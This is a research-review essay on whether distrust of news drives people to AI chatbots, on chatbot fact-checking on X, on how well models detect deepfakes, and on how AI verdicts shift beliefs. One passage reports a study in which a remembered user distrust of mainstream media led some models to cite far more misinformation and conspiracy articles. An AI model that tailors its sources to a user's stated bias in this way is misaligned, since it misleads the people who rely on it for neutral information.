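Distrust of the news gives people a reason to ask a chatbot what happened if they see it as something like a calculator, which has no agenda, but not if they see it as another product of people they already distrust. Surveys can show who uses AI, but to find out whether distrust changes what people do, researchers need an experiment that lowers some people's trust and leaves other people's unchanged.

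### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. When people learn that a machine produced or selected something, they may assume that it is objective and free of ideological bias. The idea grew out of his earlier work with Clifford Nass, in which people found news more credible if they believed a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it.

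The shortcut of assuming that a machine is impartial should appeal most to people who think the press is against them. Partisans tend to see even-handed coverage as biased in their opponents' favour, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Because a machine doesn't vote, a partisan might read the same words more charitably if they were attributed to one.

People can also take the opposite shortcut and assume that machines can't make nuanced judgements. Molina and Sundar (2022) describe this as a negative machine heuristic in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*

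### Machine bylines and AI labels

Researchers first tested the idea by changing only the byline on a news story, with mixed results. University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* describes a study in which T. F. Waddell found that readers preferred the human byline. He suggested that people expect a machine to be free of error and bias, and are easily disappointed. According to a NewsLab summary, he reported in 2019 that stories credited to a machine and a journalist together seemed more credible than stories credited to either alone. The shared byline raised credibility by making the story seem less biased, but lowered it by making the author seem less human.

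Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2022), in *AI Journalists and Reduction of Perceived Hostile Media Bias*, repeated their earlier work in two experiments with 235 and 279 US adults. They again found evidence that an AI byline brings the machine heuristic to mind, and that people who apply it see less hostile bias. Participants in the earlier work had seen only a Facebook preview, which had a neutral headline about a report on abortion and no arguments for a partisan to object to.

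*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two experiments from autumn 2022 in which 1,197 Americans read a full, balanced article on gun regulation, apparently from *USA Today*, and were told that a journalist, an AI or both together had written it. The AI byline reduced perceived hostility in both experiments, but only among people with negative or moderate views of AI. This fits poorly with the machine heuristic, which should be strongest in people who already think well of machines.

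If readers see less bias in an article attributed to AI, the reason may be more that no journalist wrote it than that a machine did. The same paper cites a 2006 experiment by Gunther and Liebhart in which partisans on the issue of genetically modified food saw strong bias in an article when it was attributed to a journalist, but not when the identical article was attributed to a student.

People can also see a source as less biased without trusting it more. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports an experiment in which people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the human ones more. An impartial source can still get facts wrong, such as whether a minister took a bribe.

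Later experiments have mostly used labels that disclose AI's involvement, and these labels tend to lower belief. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label, even when the headlines were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that trust fell only when the label described the use of AI in detail, though a one-line label did lead people to check the story's sources more. The experiment had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small fall in trust from the one-line label.

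In a Chinese experiment reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people eight posts about health and food, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half the posts were false. Some had a red label at the top warning that AI had generated them. The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but raised the credibility of false ones.

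The label made people worse at telling true posts from false ones. Lin and Zhang suggest that it made false claims look objective, while reminding readers of true posts that a machine lacks human expertise and warmth. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move their ratings towards the middle of the scale. Both kinds of post did move that way, since Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that people in a pilot study rated above 3.5 and false ones rated below 2.5.

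All these experiments concern AI as an author, whereas the substitution hypothesis is mainly about people using AI to judge claims and recordings from other sources. Someone can refuse to read a newspaper written by AI and still ask AI whether a video is fake.

### Stories about false reporting

Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, tested whether distrust of media makes people want more news from AI. In December 2024 they gave each participant one of seven short stories set in a fictional city. In six of them, either traditional or social media reported a health crisis accurately, got it wrong by mistake, or spread falsehoods about it on purpose. The seventh was about the city's harvest festival.

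Participants then said how often they intended to get news from AI, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days a week). Those given stories of false reporting by traditional media scored lower than the festival group, whether the false reporting was deliberate or not. The researchers had predicted higher scores. They interpret the result as contagious cynicism, in which people who lose faith in one kind of news come to see all of it as compromised.

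The averages are much less clear than that.

| What the story described | Intention to get news from AI, after a story about traditional media | The same, after a story about social media |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporting | 2.57 | 2.72 |
| Mistaken reporting | 2.65 | 2.49 |
| Deliberately false reporting | 2.75 | 2.97 |
| A harvest festival (one group, shown twice) | 3.11 | 3.11 |

Among the stories about traditional media, interest in AI was lowest after the one about accurate reporting. That story can't have put people off AI by making them cynical about the press, because it showed the press doing its job well. Comparing the two stories about false reporting with the accurate one isolates the effect of distrust, since all three are about the media and a health crisis. Average interest in AI was 0.08 and 0.18 points higher after the stories about false reporting, which points slightly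 towards substitution, but neither difference was significant.

The festival group may be unusual, because its average intention of 3.11 was well above the average for the whole sample, which was 2.78 before the stories and 2.75 afterwards. Reading about a health crisis might make people think of established news organisations, or the festival group's average might have been high by chance. The differences between it and the two false-news groups had p-values of 0.039 and 0.018, so chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about 4% and 2% of the time. However, four groups allow six comparisons, and neither difference would be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many.

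Exclusions may have made the groups less comparable, because removing people after they have read the story can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. Rasul and colleagues removed 201 of their 838 participants for failing to recall which type of media the story discussed and the name of the town. The published group sizes imply that 81 people remained in the festival group, compared with an average of about 93 in each of the others. If the groups started out equal in size, the festival group lost about a third of its members, while the others lost less than a quarter on average. The question about media doesn't suit a story about a harvest festival, which may explain the difference.

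It is also unclear how much the stories lowered trust. Rasul and colleagues measured trust in media only before people read the stories, and afterwards checked only that people had understood them. Those who read about false reporting in traditional media planned to use traditional news about as much as the festival group did (3.05 and 3.14, compared with 3.18). If the stories barely put people off newspapers and television, they were unlikely to drive people to AI.

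The social media stories give spillover slightly more support. Interest in AI was lowest after the story about mistakes. It was significantly lower than in the festival group, and the difference from the group that read about accurate reporting was nearly significant. But the story about deliberate lies had no significant effect, even though lies should damage trust more than honest mistakes.

A small effect would also be hard to find because the experiment measured the outcome with a single question about intentions. The question gave ChatGPT, Alexa and Siri as examples of AI, so people may have had quite different products in mind. The researchers wrote down their predictions in advance but, because of a misunderstanding, did not post them online before collecting the data.

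In the data, people who trusted the media more also intended to get slightly more news from AI, with a correlation of about 0.15. If people were using AI as a substitute for media they distrust, we would expect a negative correlation. Trust in media accounts for only about 2% of the variation in intended AI use, and the correlation may reflect a general readiness to trust or a general interest in news. Intended use of AI for news was much more closely related to intended use of social media for news, with a correlation of 0.54.

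Rasul, Oh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,005 US adults for *When Distrust Shapes News Choice* and found that people who think the news is false used television and newspapers less for news, and YouTube and TikTok more. These people may be replacing traditional news sources, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, but with social media rather than AI.

### Newspaper readers who failed a quiz

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment they ran in Germany with the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025. They measured what readers did as well as what they said they would do. Half of the 17,199 readers took a quiz on which pictures were AI-generated. They got 28% of the answers right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The other half had to name the countries shown in real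 pictures, which they found easy.

The quiz about AI made people more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in news outlets, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Trust in that newspaper fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's pages rose by 2.5% over the next three days among readers whose browsing the researchers could follow. After five months, about 1 percentage point more of the readers who took the quiz still subscribed, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations.

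Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how reliance rose while trust fell. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can limit the damage by checking what it prints. Its readers therefore trust it a little less but have more reason to use it, because the alternatives have got worse faster.

A chatbot could gain in the same way if people thought it resisted fakes better than their other sources. But these readers already trusted their newspaper almost completely, and 94% of them subscribed to it, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. They may have credited the newspaper for warning them, too. The experiment didn't measure whether they consulted AI. A separate German trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, began in September 2025 with about 150,000 subscribers, and its registration also lists news use and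 subscriptions as the outcomes.

### Taking a machine's judgement

Research on AI as a judge gives more support to the idea that people turn to AI when they distrust other sources. In a study described in Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Molina and Sundar showed 676 Americans a social media post and told them whether an AI, a person or both had flagged it as hate speech or suicidal ideation. People who distrusted others tended to trust the AI's decisions more. So did conservatives, and Molina and Sundar think this may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced users of technology trusted the AI less.

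Molina and Sundar measured distrust but did not change it, so something else about distrustful people might explain the result. Flagging hate speech is also a different task from establishing what happened. Experiments on fact-checks have produced conflicting results about which political side responds better to AI. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that AI checks outperformed human ones mainly among progressives, while LSE (2025) describes AI checks as working especially well on Republicans.

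If distrust of media spilled over strongly to AI, people should be reluctant to let AI identify AI-generated forgeries. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found little sign of such reluctance among students in Osaka. In the main experiment, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated how much of each a human had written. They knew that AI had written many of the articles in whole or in part. They then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or a fellow student and could revise their own.

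The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A student who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.59 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.33 for advice from fellow students. ChatGPT's estimates were barely more accurate, at 72.1% compared with 71.9% on the researchers' measure, so the students were mostly responding to who gave the advice. In further sessions in 2025, students gave slightly more weight to advice from linguistic experts than to advice from ChatGPT (0.55 compared with 0.51).

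The experiment used text from GPT-2, already an old model, and the students received advice without having to ask for it. Fu and Hanaki also didn't lower anyone's trust in media, so the results show that many people accept AI as a judge, but not that distrust makes it more attractive.

A distrustful person who does turn to AI may also get different sources from other users. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave AI agents a stored memory that the user distrusted mainstream media. Across six models, this raised the share of answers that cited misinformation or conspiracy articles by 6.3 percentage points. The increase came from Anthropic's Claude models, with Opus 5.5 rising from 24% to 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited such articles. An agent can cite an article to criticise it, but someone who gave up on newspapers to get a neutral view could end up reading conspiracy sites that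 an AI recommended.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people shown deepfakes consult an AI, or follow its advice, more than people who saw none. Fu and Hanaki describe a related experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which people judged deepfake videos more accurately after seeing an AI model's prediction, and did better than the model alone. But participants did not have to decide whether to consult the model, and the experiment had no comparison group whose trust in recordings had not been disturbed.

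A better experiment would start by randomly dividing people into four groups. The first would try to tell AI-generated clips from real ones and then learn how badly they did. The second would do the same with fakes that actors staged or editors cut together, without any mention of AI. The third would read about reporters getting stories wrong, and the fourth would watch real clips and guess where they were filmed. If people avoid AI because it made the fakes, the first group should avoid it more than the second. The third group would show whether distrust of journalists has the same effect as distrust of recordings.

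Everyone would then watch an unfamiliar news clip and earn money for judging correctly whether it was real. Before answering, they could consult a chatbot, a newspaper, a fact-checking site or nobody, and the researchers would record their choice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly counted visits to AI and other sources, but it let participants go anywhere on the web, so it didn't capture the answers they found. Some participants may also have used a separate browser window to avoid tracking. A fixed set of sources inside the experiment would avoid both problems.

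People who choose the chatbot probably believe it more than others would, so their reactions can't show how distrust affects belief in its answers. For a second clip, the researchers would therefore give everyone a verdict, randomly credited to an AI or to journalists, and measure how far people's views moved towards that verdict. They would ask about trust in recordings, news organisations and AI last, so that the questions couldn't influence anyone's choices. The answers would show whether the first stage had lowered trust.

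The next table shows what each hypothesis predicts for people who have just seen AI fakes, compared with people who saw only real clips.

| Hypothesis | People who check the clip anywhere | AI's share of those checks | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Same or more | Rises | Doesn't fall |
| Spillover | Same or more | Falls | Falls |
| Both at once | Same or more | Could rise or fall | Falls |
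| Learned helplessness | Fewer | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

A frightening quiz might make people check everything more, using both newspapers and chatbots, so the share of checks done with AI matters more than the number of people who ask it.

If 20% of people who saw only real clips consulted the chatbot, each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. An experiment with groups the size of those in Rasul and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 38%.

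The sample should also include many people who have no news outlet they trust. The German readers could turn to a newspaper they trusted when they learned that they couldn't spot a fake. People without one have the most to gain from a chatbot, so if even they don't turn to AI because of deepfakes, substitution is probably rare.

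## How people use AI to check claims, and how often it is right

On the social network X, people can ask an AI chatbot to check a post by tagging the chatbot in a reply with a question like "is this true?" The chatbot answers in the thread. Two that people often ask are Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity. Because these exchanges are public, researchers can observe how people use the chatbots instead of relying only on surveys.

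### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language request for a fact-check that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. There were 1,671,841 of them, mostly about politics, economics and current events, and they made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that "is this true?" was the most common message people sent Grok in its first six months on X. Tens of thousands of people a day were still asking Grok for fact-checks in March 2026, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

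The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. People may pick the chatbot they associate with their own side, much as they pick a newspaper. Republicans trust the news less, which could explain why more of them asked Grok, but if distrust of the press were sending people to AI in general, Republicans should also have outnumbered Democrats among the people who asked Perplexity.

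Renault and colleagues found a similar party divide in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. When participants knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Reading the chatbots' fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

People who ask Grok because they distrust journalists may still get answers based on journalists' work. Mantzarlis finds that Grok still relies on sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Reuters and Wikipedia. Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and ordinary people.

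In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from March to May 2025. They used Gemma 3, a Google model, to sort the questions by purpose. About 18% asked whether something was true, and another 37% asked for general information. The 18% is well above the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams used different definitions and covered different languages and months.

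In this sample, 77% of users asked Grok only one question, which Bobek and colleagues take as a sign that adoption is shallow. Sampling alone could produce most of that result. The sample contains about 2,000 exchanges a day. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, a report from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days of June 2025. Even someone who questioned Grok every day would probably appear in such a sample only once, if at all.

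Grok's main advantage is speed. It took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer, and people who wanted it to verify something typically asked 6 hours after the post. X also has Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers. A note appears under a post once raters who have tended to disagree in the past find it helpful. Among posts in the sample that got a note, this typically took 21 hours. But half of Grok's replies had no more than 44 views, so few people besides the person who asked will have read them, whereas everyone who comes across the post can see a note.

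Chatbots may be replacing some of the volunteers who contribute to Community Notes on X. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to project Community Notes activity for the next three. People requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Something else may have caused the drop, and Bobek and colleagues found that posts with many questions to Grok were about as likely as others to get a helpful note. If Zhou and Hou are right, surveys about trust in news would miss this change, because AI is replacing other members of the public rather than journalists.

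### What a checker does with a suspect clip

A checker given a suspect clip typically reads the post, searches for information about it, inspects the picture or video, and writes a verdict. Human Progress' *LLMs show promising capabilities for fact checking on social media* describes an AI system that drafts Community Notes in roughly this way, searching both the web and X. A chatbot may skip one of these steps, and the user usually can't tell.

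In June 2025, after Iran struck Israel, a fake AI-generated video of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views. X users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. DFRLab found that, before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport.

An AI checker receives a post's caption, perhaps the rest of the thread, and whatever media the system passes on. If the system passes on only a link to a picture, the checker may never process the picture, but it will still have the caption. A caption that mentions Tel Aviv, for example, can lead it to search for news about Tel Aviv.

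In the first hours after an event, a search will often find reports about the event but nothing about a particular clip. Another fake video from the same week showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it authentic in several replies, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN that weren't about the video. In Hardwig's terms, Grok's users relied on a chain of testimony in which nobody had examined the clip. This may be why Grok does badly with breaking news. According to Mantzarlis, it made confident but false statements about American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach.

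Many systems inspect a video by taking still frames from it, which can lose the sound and any flaws in the movement. The model can also misread what is in the frames. The only text in the airport video was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic, but Grok wrote in some replies that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", and in others that the airport was in Tehran.

Finally, the chatbot writes its verdict, which may differ each time. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage to the airport within the same minute. DFRLab found this by comparing hundreds of replies, but someone who asks only once gets a confident answer and can't see that the replies are inconsistent.

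The reasons a chatbot gives for its verdict may not help people judge whether it is right, either. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 1,667 adults with 19 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The best models beat the young adults at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. But the visual clues they cited fitted their verdicts whether or not those were right, and their stated confidence was mostly uninformative. So if a chatbot cites a strange shadow as proof that a photograph is fake, that explanation adds little evidence beyond the verdict itself.

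Grok's answers about the airport improved after people corrected the post. The earliest screenshot showing a Community Note is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok was citing the note by 2:40. It cited the note 67 times, although a few later replies still called the video real.

The 31% comes from replies to one video, so it isn't Grok's error rate for the war. DFRLab collected about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict to see what people were asking about, but did not grade them all. Nearly half were about misinformation and verification. Grok did better with a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it couldn't verify the rumour.

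### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they had both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, and in the remaining third they disagreed less sharply. The researchers also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%.

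The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so a chatbot as good as a typical fact-checker would also have scored about 64%. Grok's score therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong about 45% of the time. Both chatbots scored significantly lower than 64%, though the gap was not huge.

These results are from 2025, and even then Grok could do better. The versions that xAI offered to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the one on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, with no significant shortfall. A free chatbot that answers in public within minutes may have less computing power for each question.

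In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested which improvements most help models check political claims. They asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. For each claim, a model had to choose the same label as PolitiFact, out of six ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

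The researchers scored each model by macro F1. The F1 score for each label combines how often the model was right when it used that label and what share of the claims that deserved the label received it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the labels, and a perfect score is 1. If all six labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17. Standard models that relied only on what they had learned in training scored between about 0.1 and 0.3.

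Models designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

The largest gains came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, retrieved from a database by their similarity to each claim. GPT-4o then scored as high as 0.90, and scores rose by an average of 233% across all the models. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary from Stanford, where DeVerna works, concludes that better evidence matters more than smarter models.

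That conclusion goes a little too far, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system supplied six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that chatbots can pass on a fact-check that people have already done, but not how well they would judge a new claim if they had good evidence and no verdict to copy. Copying probably also explains part of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim being checked in 46% of its answers.

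Today's models may well score higher on the same claims. But an hour after a clip appears, there may be no fact-check for a model to find, so it would have to investigate the clip on its own. DeVerna and colleagues did not test models on breaking news, and they expect performance there could be worse.

In a test from August 2026, chatbots did well on false stories spread by governments. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the error.

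In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked most of the false stories and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Those summaries may matter more than the chatbots, because far more people told the Reuters Institute they would check a suspicious story with a search engine than with a chatbot.

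### Fake pictures and misplaced footage in 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on claims before anyone had published an answer for them to find. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to several models shortly before publishing their article, then again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.

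The reporters recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate, but its list shows what kinds of mistakes the models made. Of the 33 errors from before publication, 27 were about a picture or video. The table sorts them by type.

| What one or more models got wrong | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Called an AI-generated or edited picture or video real | 14 | A fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane |
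| Gave the wrong place, date or event for real footage | 10 | A fire in Glasgow, described as a fire in Tel Aviv |
| Mistook fiction for real footage | 2 | A video game clip, described as Israeli missile defences |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 | A market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020 |

Almost half of these errors did not involve AI-generated or edited pictures. The footage of the Glasgow fire was real, so even a perfect detector of AI images would not have helped someone check whether the fire was in Tel Aviv. To answer that, a checker has to recognise the place or find an earlier copy of the video.

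Full Fact's finding of only one case of real footage being called fake offers little reassurance, because it was asking about misinformation and most of its questions gave the models little opportunity to make that mistake. Such mistakes can help people who lie about real footage. Full Fact had earlier found that Grok wrongly identified a video of a London rally, shared by the Metropolitan Police, as footage of a protest in 2020.

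Grok 4 made 23 of the 33 errors, alone or with other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 7, the two older Gemini models made 10 and 11, and ChatGPT 5 made 9. This suggests that newer models do better, although Full Fact may not have put every question to every model.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through interfaces meant for software developers, which differ from the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. OpenAI's point about links seems fair. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT 5 described a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus. Mistakes that large suggest the models had not processed the picture. But people often paste links into chatbots, and the answer should make clear when the model couldn't open one.

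Google also reported that its Gemini website debunked all the same claims when the company tried them, but Full Fact had published its articles by then, so Gemini could have found the answers there. When Full Fact ran a second round of questions after its article on the Ryanair picture came out, every model that had called the picture real gave the right answer.

The models still made some errors after publication. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still labeled an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrongly labeled the footage of the market fire as AI-generated. Grok 4 corrected a false claim about a statement by New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrote that he was not the mayor.

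### Newer models and newer fakes

Tests that give models the video itself avoid the problem with links. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, published in August 2026, tested ten general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on real and AI-generated videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. The models' results were unreliable and varied with the wording of the question and the software used to make the fake.

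In part of the test, the only fakes were the 633 AI-generated videos that every human reviewer had taken for real. On a mix of these and real videos, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 54.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real videos a model gets right and the share of fakes it gets right, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini would do better on typical fakes, since these were the hardest, but these are also the ones people most need help with.

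Software built specifically to detect fakes did no better. The same researchers tested seven detectors that had scored between 68% and 99% on older collections of videos. The score is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen real video, so 50% is no better than guessing. On the new videos, the detectors averaged between 44% and 57%, depending on which software had made the fakes.

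Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, got a similar result with clips of people speaking in public, such as official statements and studio interviews. The fakes came from seven recent video generators. The best detectors performed close to chance, while people correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. Real clips were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as fakes to be judged real, almost the same likelihood ratio as for the silent everyday scenes that Xue and colleagues tested.

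Sharing a video makes detection even harder, partly because apps often compress videos, which destroys small traces that a detector could use. In the study of crisis videos, models trained specially to spot AI-generated video caught 46% of the original fakes, but only 1.4% after the clips were altered to simulate spreading on social media. A clip that someone uploads from a group chat is likely to be closer to the altered versions than to the originals.

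Models have improved since August. The newest evidence on how well they interpret images is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

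Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), an October test of 24 models on harder visual puzzles, attributes 53% of failures to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. So the models may now be better at reasoning about what is in a clip than at seeing it. One question in Humanity's First Exam is about the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Grok failed at a similar task in 2025, reading a sign in the airport video. Models still make mistakes of this kind, though the best now make few.

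Neither test included questions about whether a picture or video was genuine. Kelly and colleagues also built their questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday use. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to count mugs doesn't show that it is much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at spotting fake video, though it may be. Even perfect perception may not be enough, because a good fake may contain no visible mistakes.

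A checker's verdict is therefore much more useful when someone has already investigated the clip. Suppose the viewer who gives the minister's clip a 50% chance of being genuine asks a chatbot about it within an hour. The clip is hard to judge, and the chatbot has only the picture to go on. If the chatbot does as well as Gemini did on the hardest crisis videos, and is as likely to call a fake clip real as to call a real clip fake, an answer of "real" should raise her estimate to about 55%.

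If she asks two days later, a broadcaster may have interviewed the guest who filmed the clip and published its findings. A chatbot that reports those findings accurately could bring her close to the 95% she would reach by relying directly on a careful outlet. Both answers might be equally short and confident, so she should ask the chatbot who has examined the clip, then open the link to check that the article is about the same video.

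## How AI verdicts change what people believe

Whether AI checkers leave people better informed depends on both their accuracy (how often their verdicts are right) and their persuasiveness (how far those verdicts move people's beliefs towards them). Many experiments measure only persuasiveness, but a large effect on beliefs makes people better informed only if the checker is usually right.

### An early experiment with ChatGPT

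In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some also saw fact-checks by people, and some could click to reveal ChatGPT's.

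ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines as false, but its fact-checks did not help participants tell true headlines from false ones. Discernment (the gap between belief in true and false headlines) was 4.5 percentage points lower among participants who had to read ChatGPT's fact-checks than among those who saw only the headlines, though this difference could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. The table shows how ChatGPT's verdicts changed belief in the headlines.

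| The headline was | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Fell by 13 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Rose by 9 points |

Both significant changes were in the wrong direction. They involved only six of the 40 headlines but account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in average discernment. When ChatGPT was unsure, it often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it. Someone who had thought a headline absurd may have taken that as mild support. But there were only two false headlines of this kind, so the rise may have had more to do with those headlines than with ChatGPT's uncertainty in general.

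ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines seem to have had little effect because people needed more help recognising true ones. The human fact-checks also barely changed belief in false headlines, and worked mainly by raising belief in true ones by 16 points. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, so it had little chance of doing the same. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and puts the model's overall accuracy at 52%.

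Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks looked at slightly more than half of them. When they looked, they were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false than when they didn't look. The verdicts probably didn't cause this, because people who had to read the same verdicts showed no such increase. More likely, people already inclined to believe a headline were more eager to see its fact-check.

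### Newer models with web search

Unlike ChatGPT 3.5 in that experiment, the GPT-5.1 chatbot used in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) could search the web. 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated it again. One version of the chatbot had left-leaning sources and instructions, and the other had right-leaning ones. In one experiment participants used both versions, and in the other they chose one.

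The chatbots were right between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the version and whether the headlines were true. The next table shows the average change in trust.

| The headline was | Chatbot's verdict | Participants used both chatbots | Participants chose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
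| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. If people always react this way, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will raise trust in true headlines by about 0.74 points on average, and one that is right half the time will leave it roughly unchanged. When the chatbot wrongly endorsed a false headline, trust rose at most half as much as when it correctly endorsed a true one. This may be because participants relied partly on their own judgement, or because the chatbot's evidence for false headlines was less convincing.

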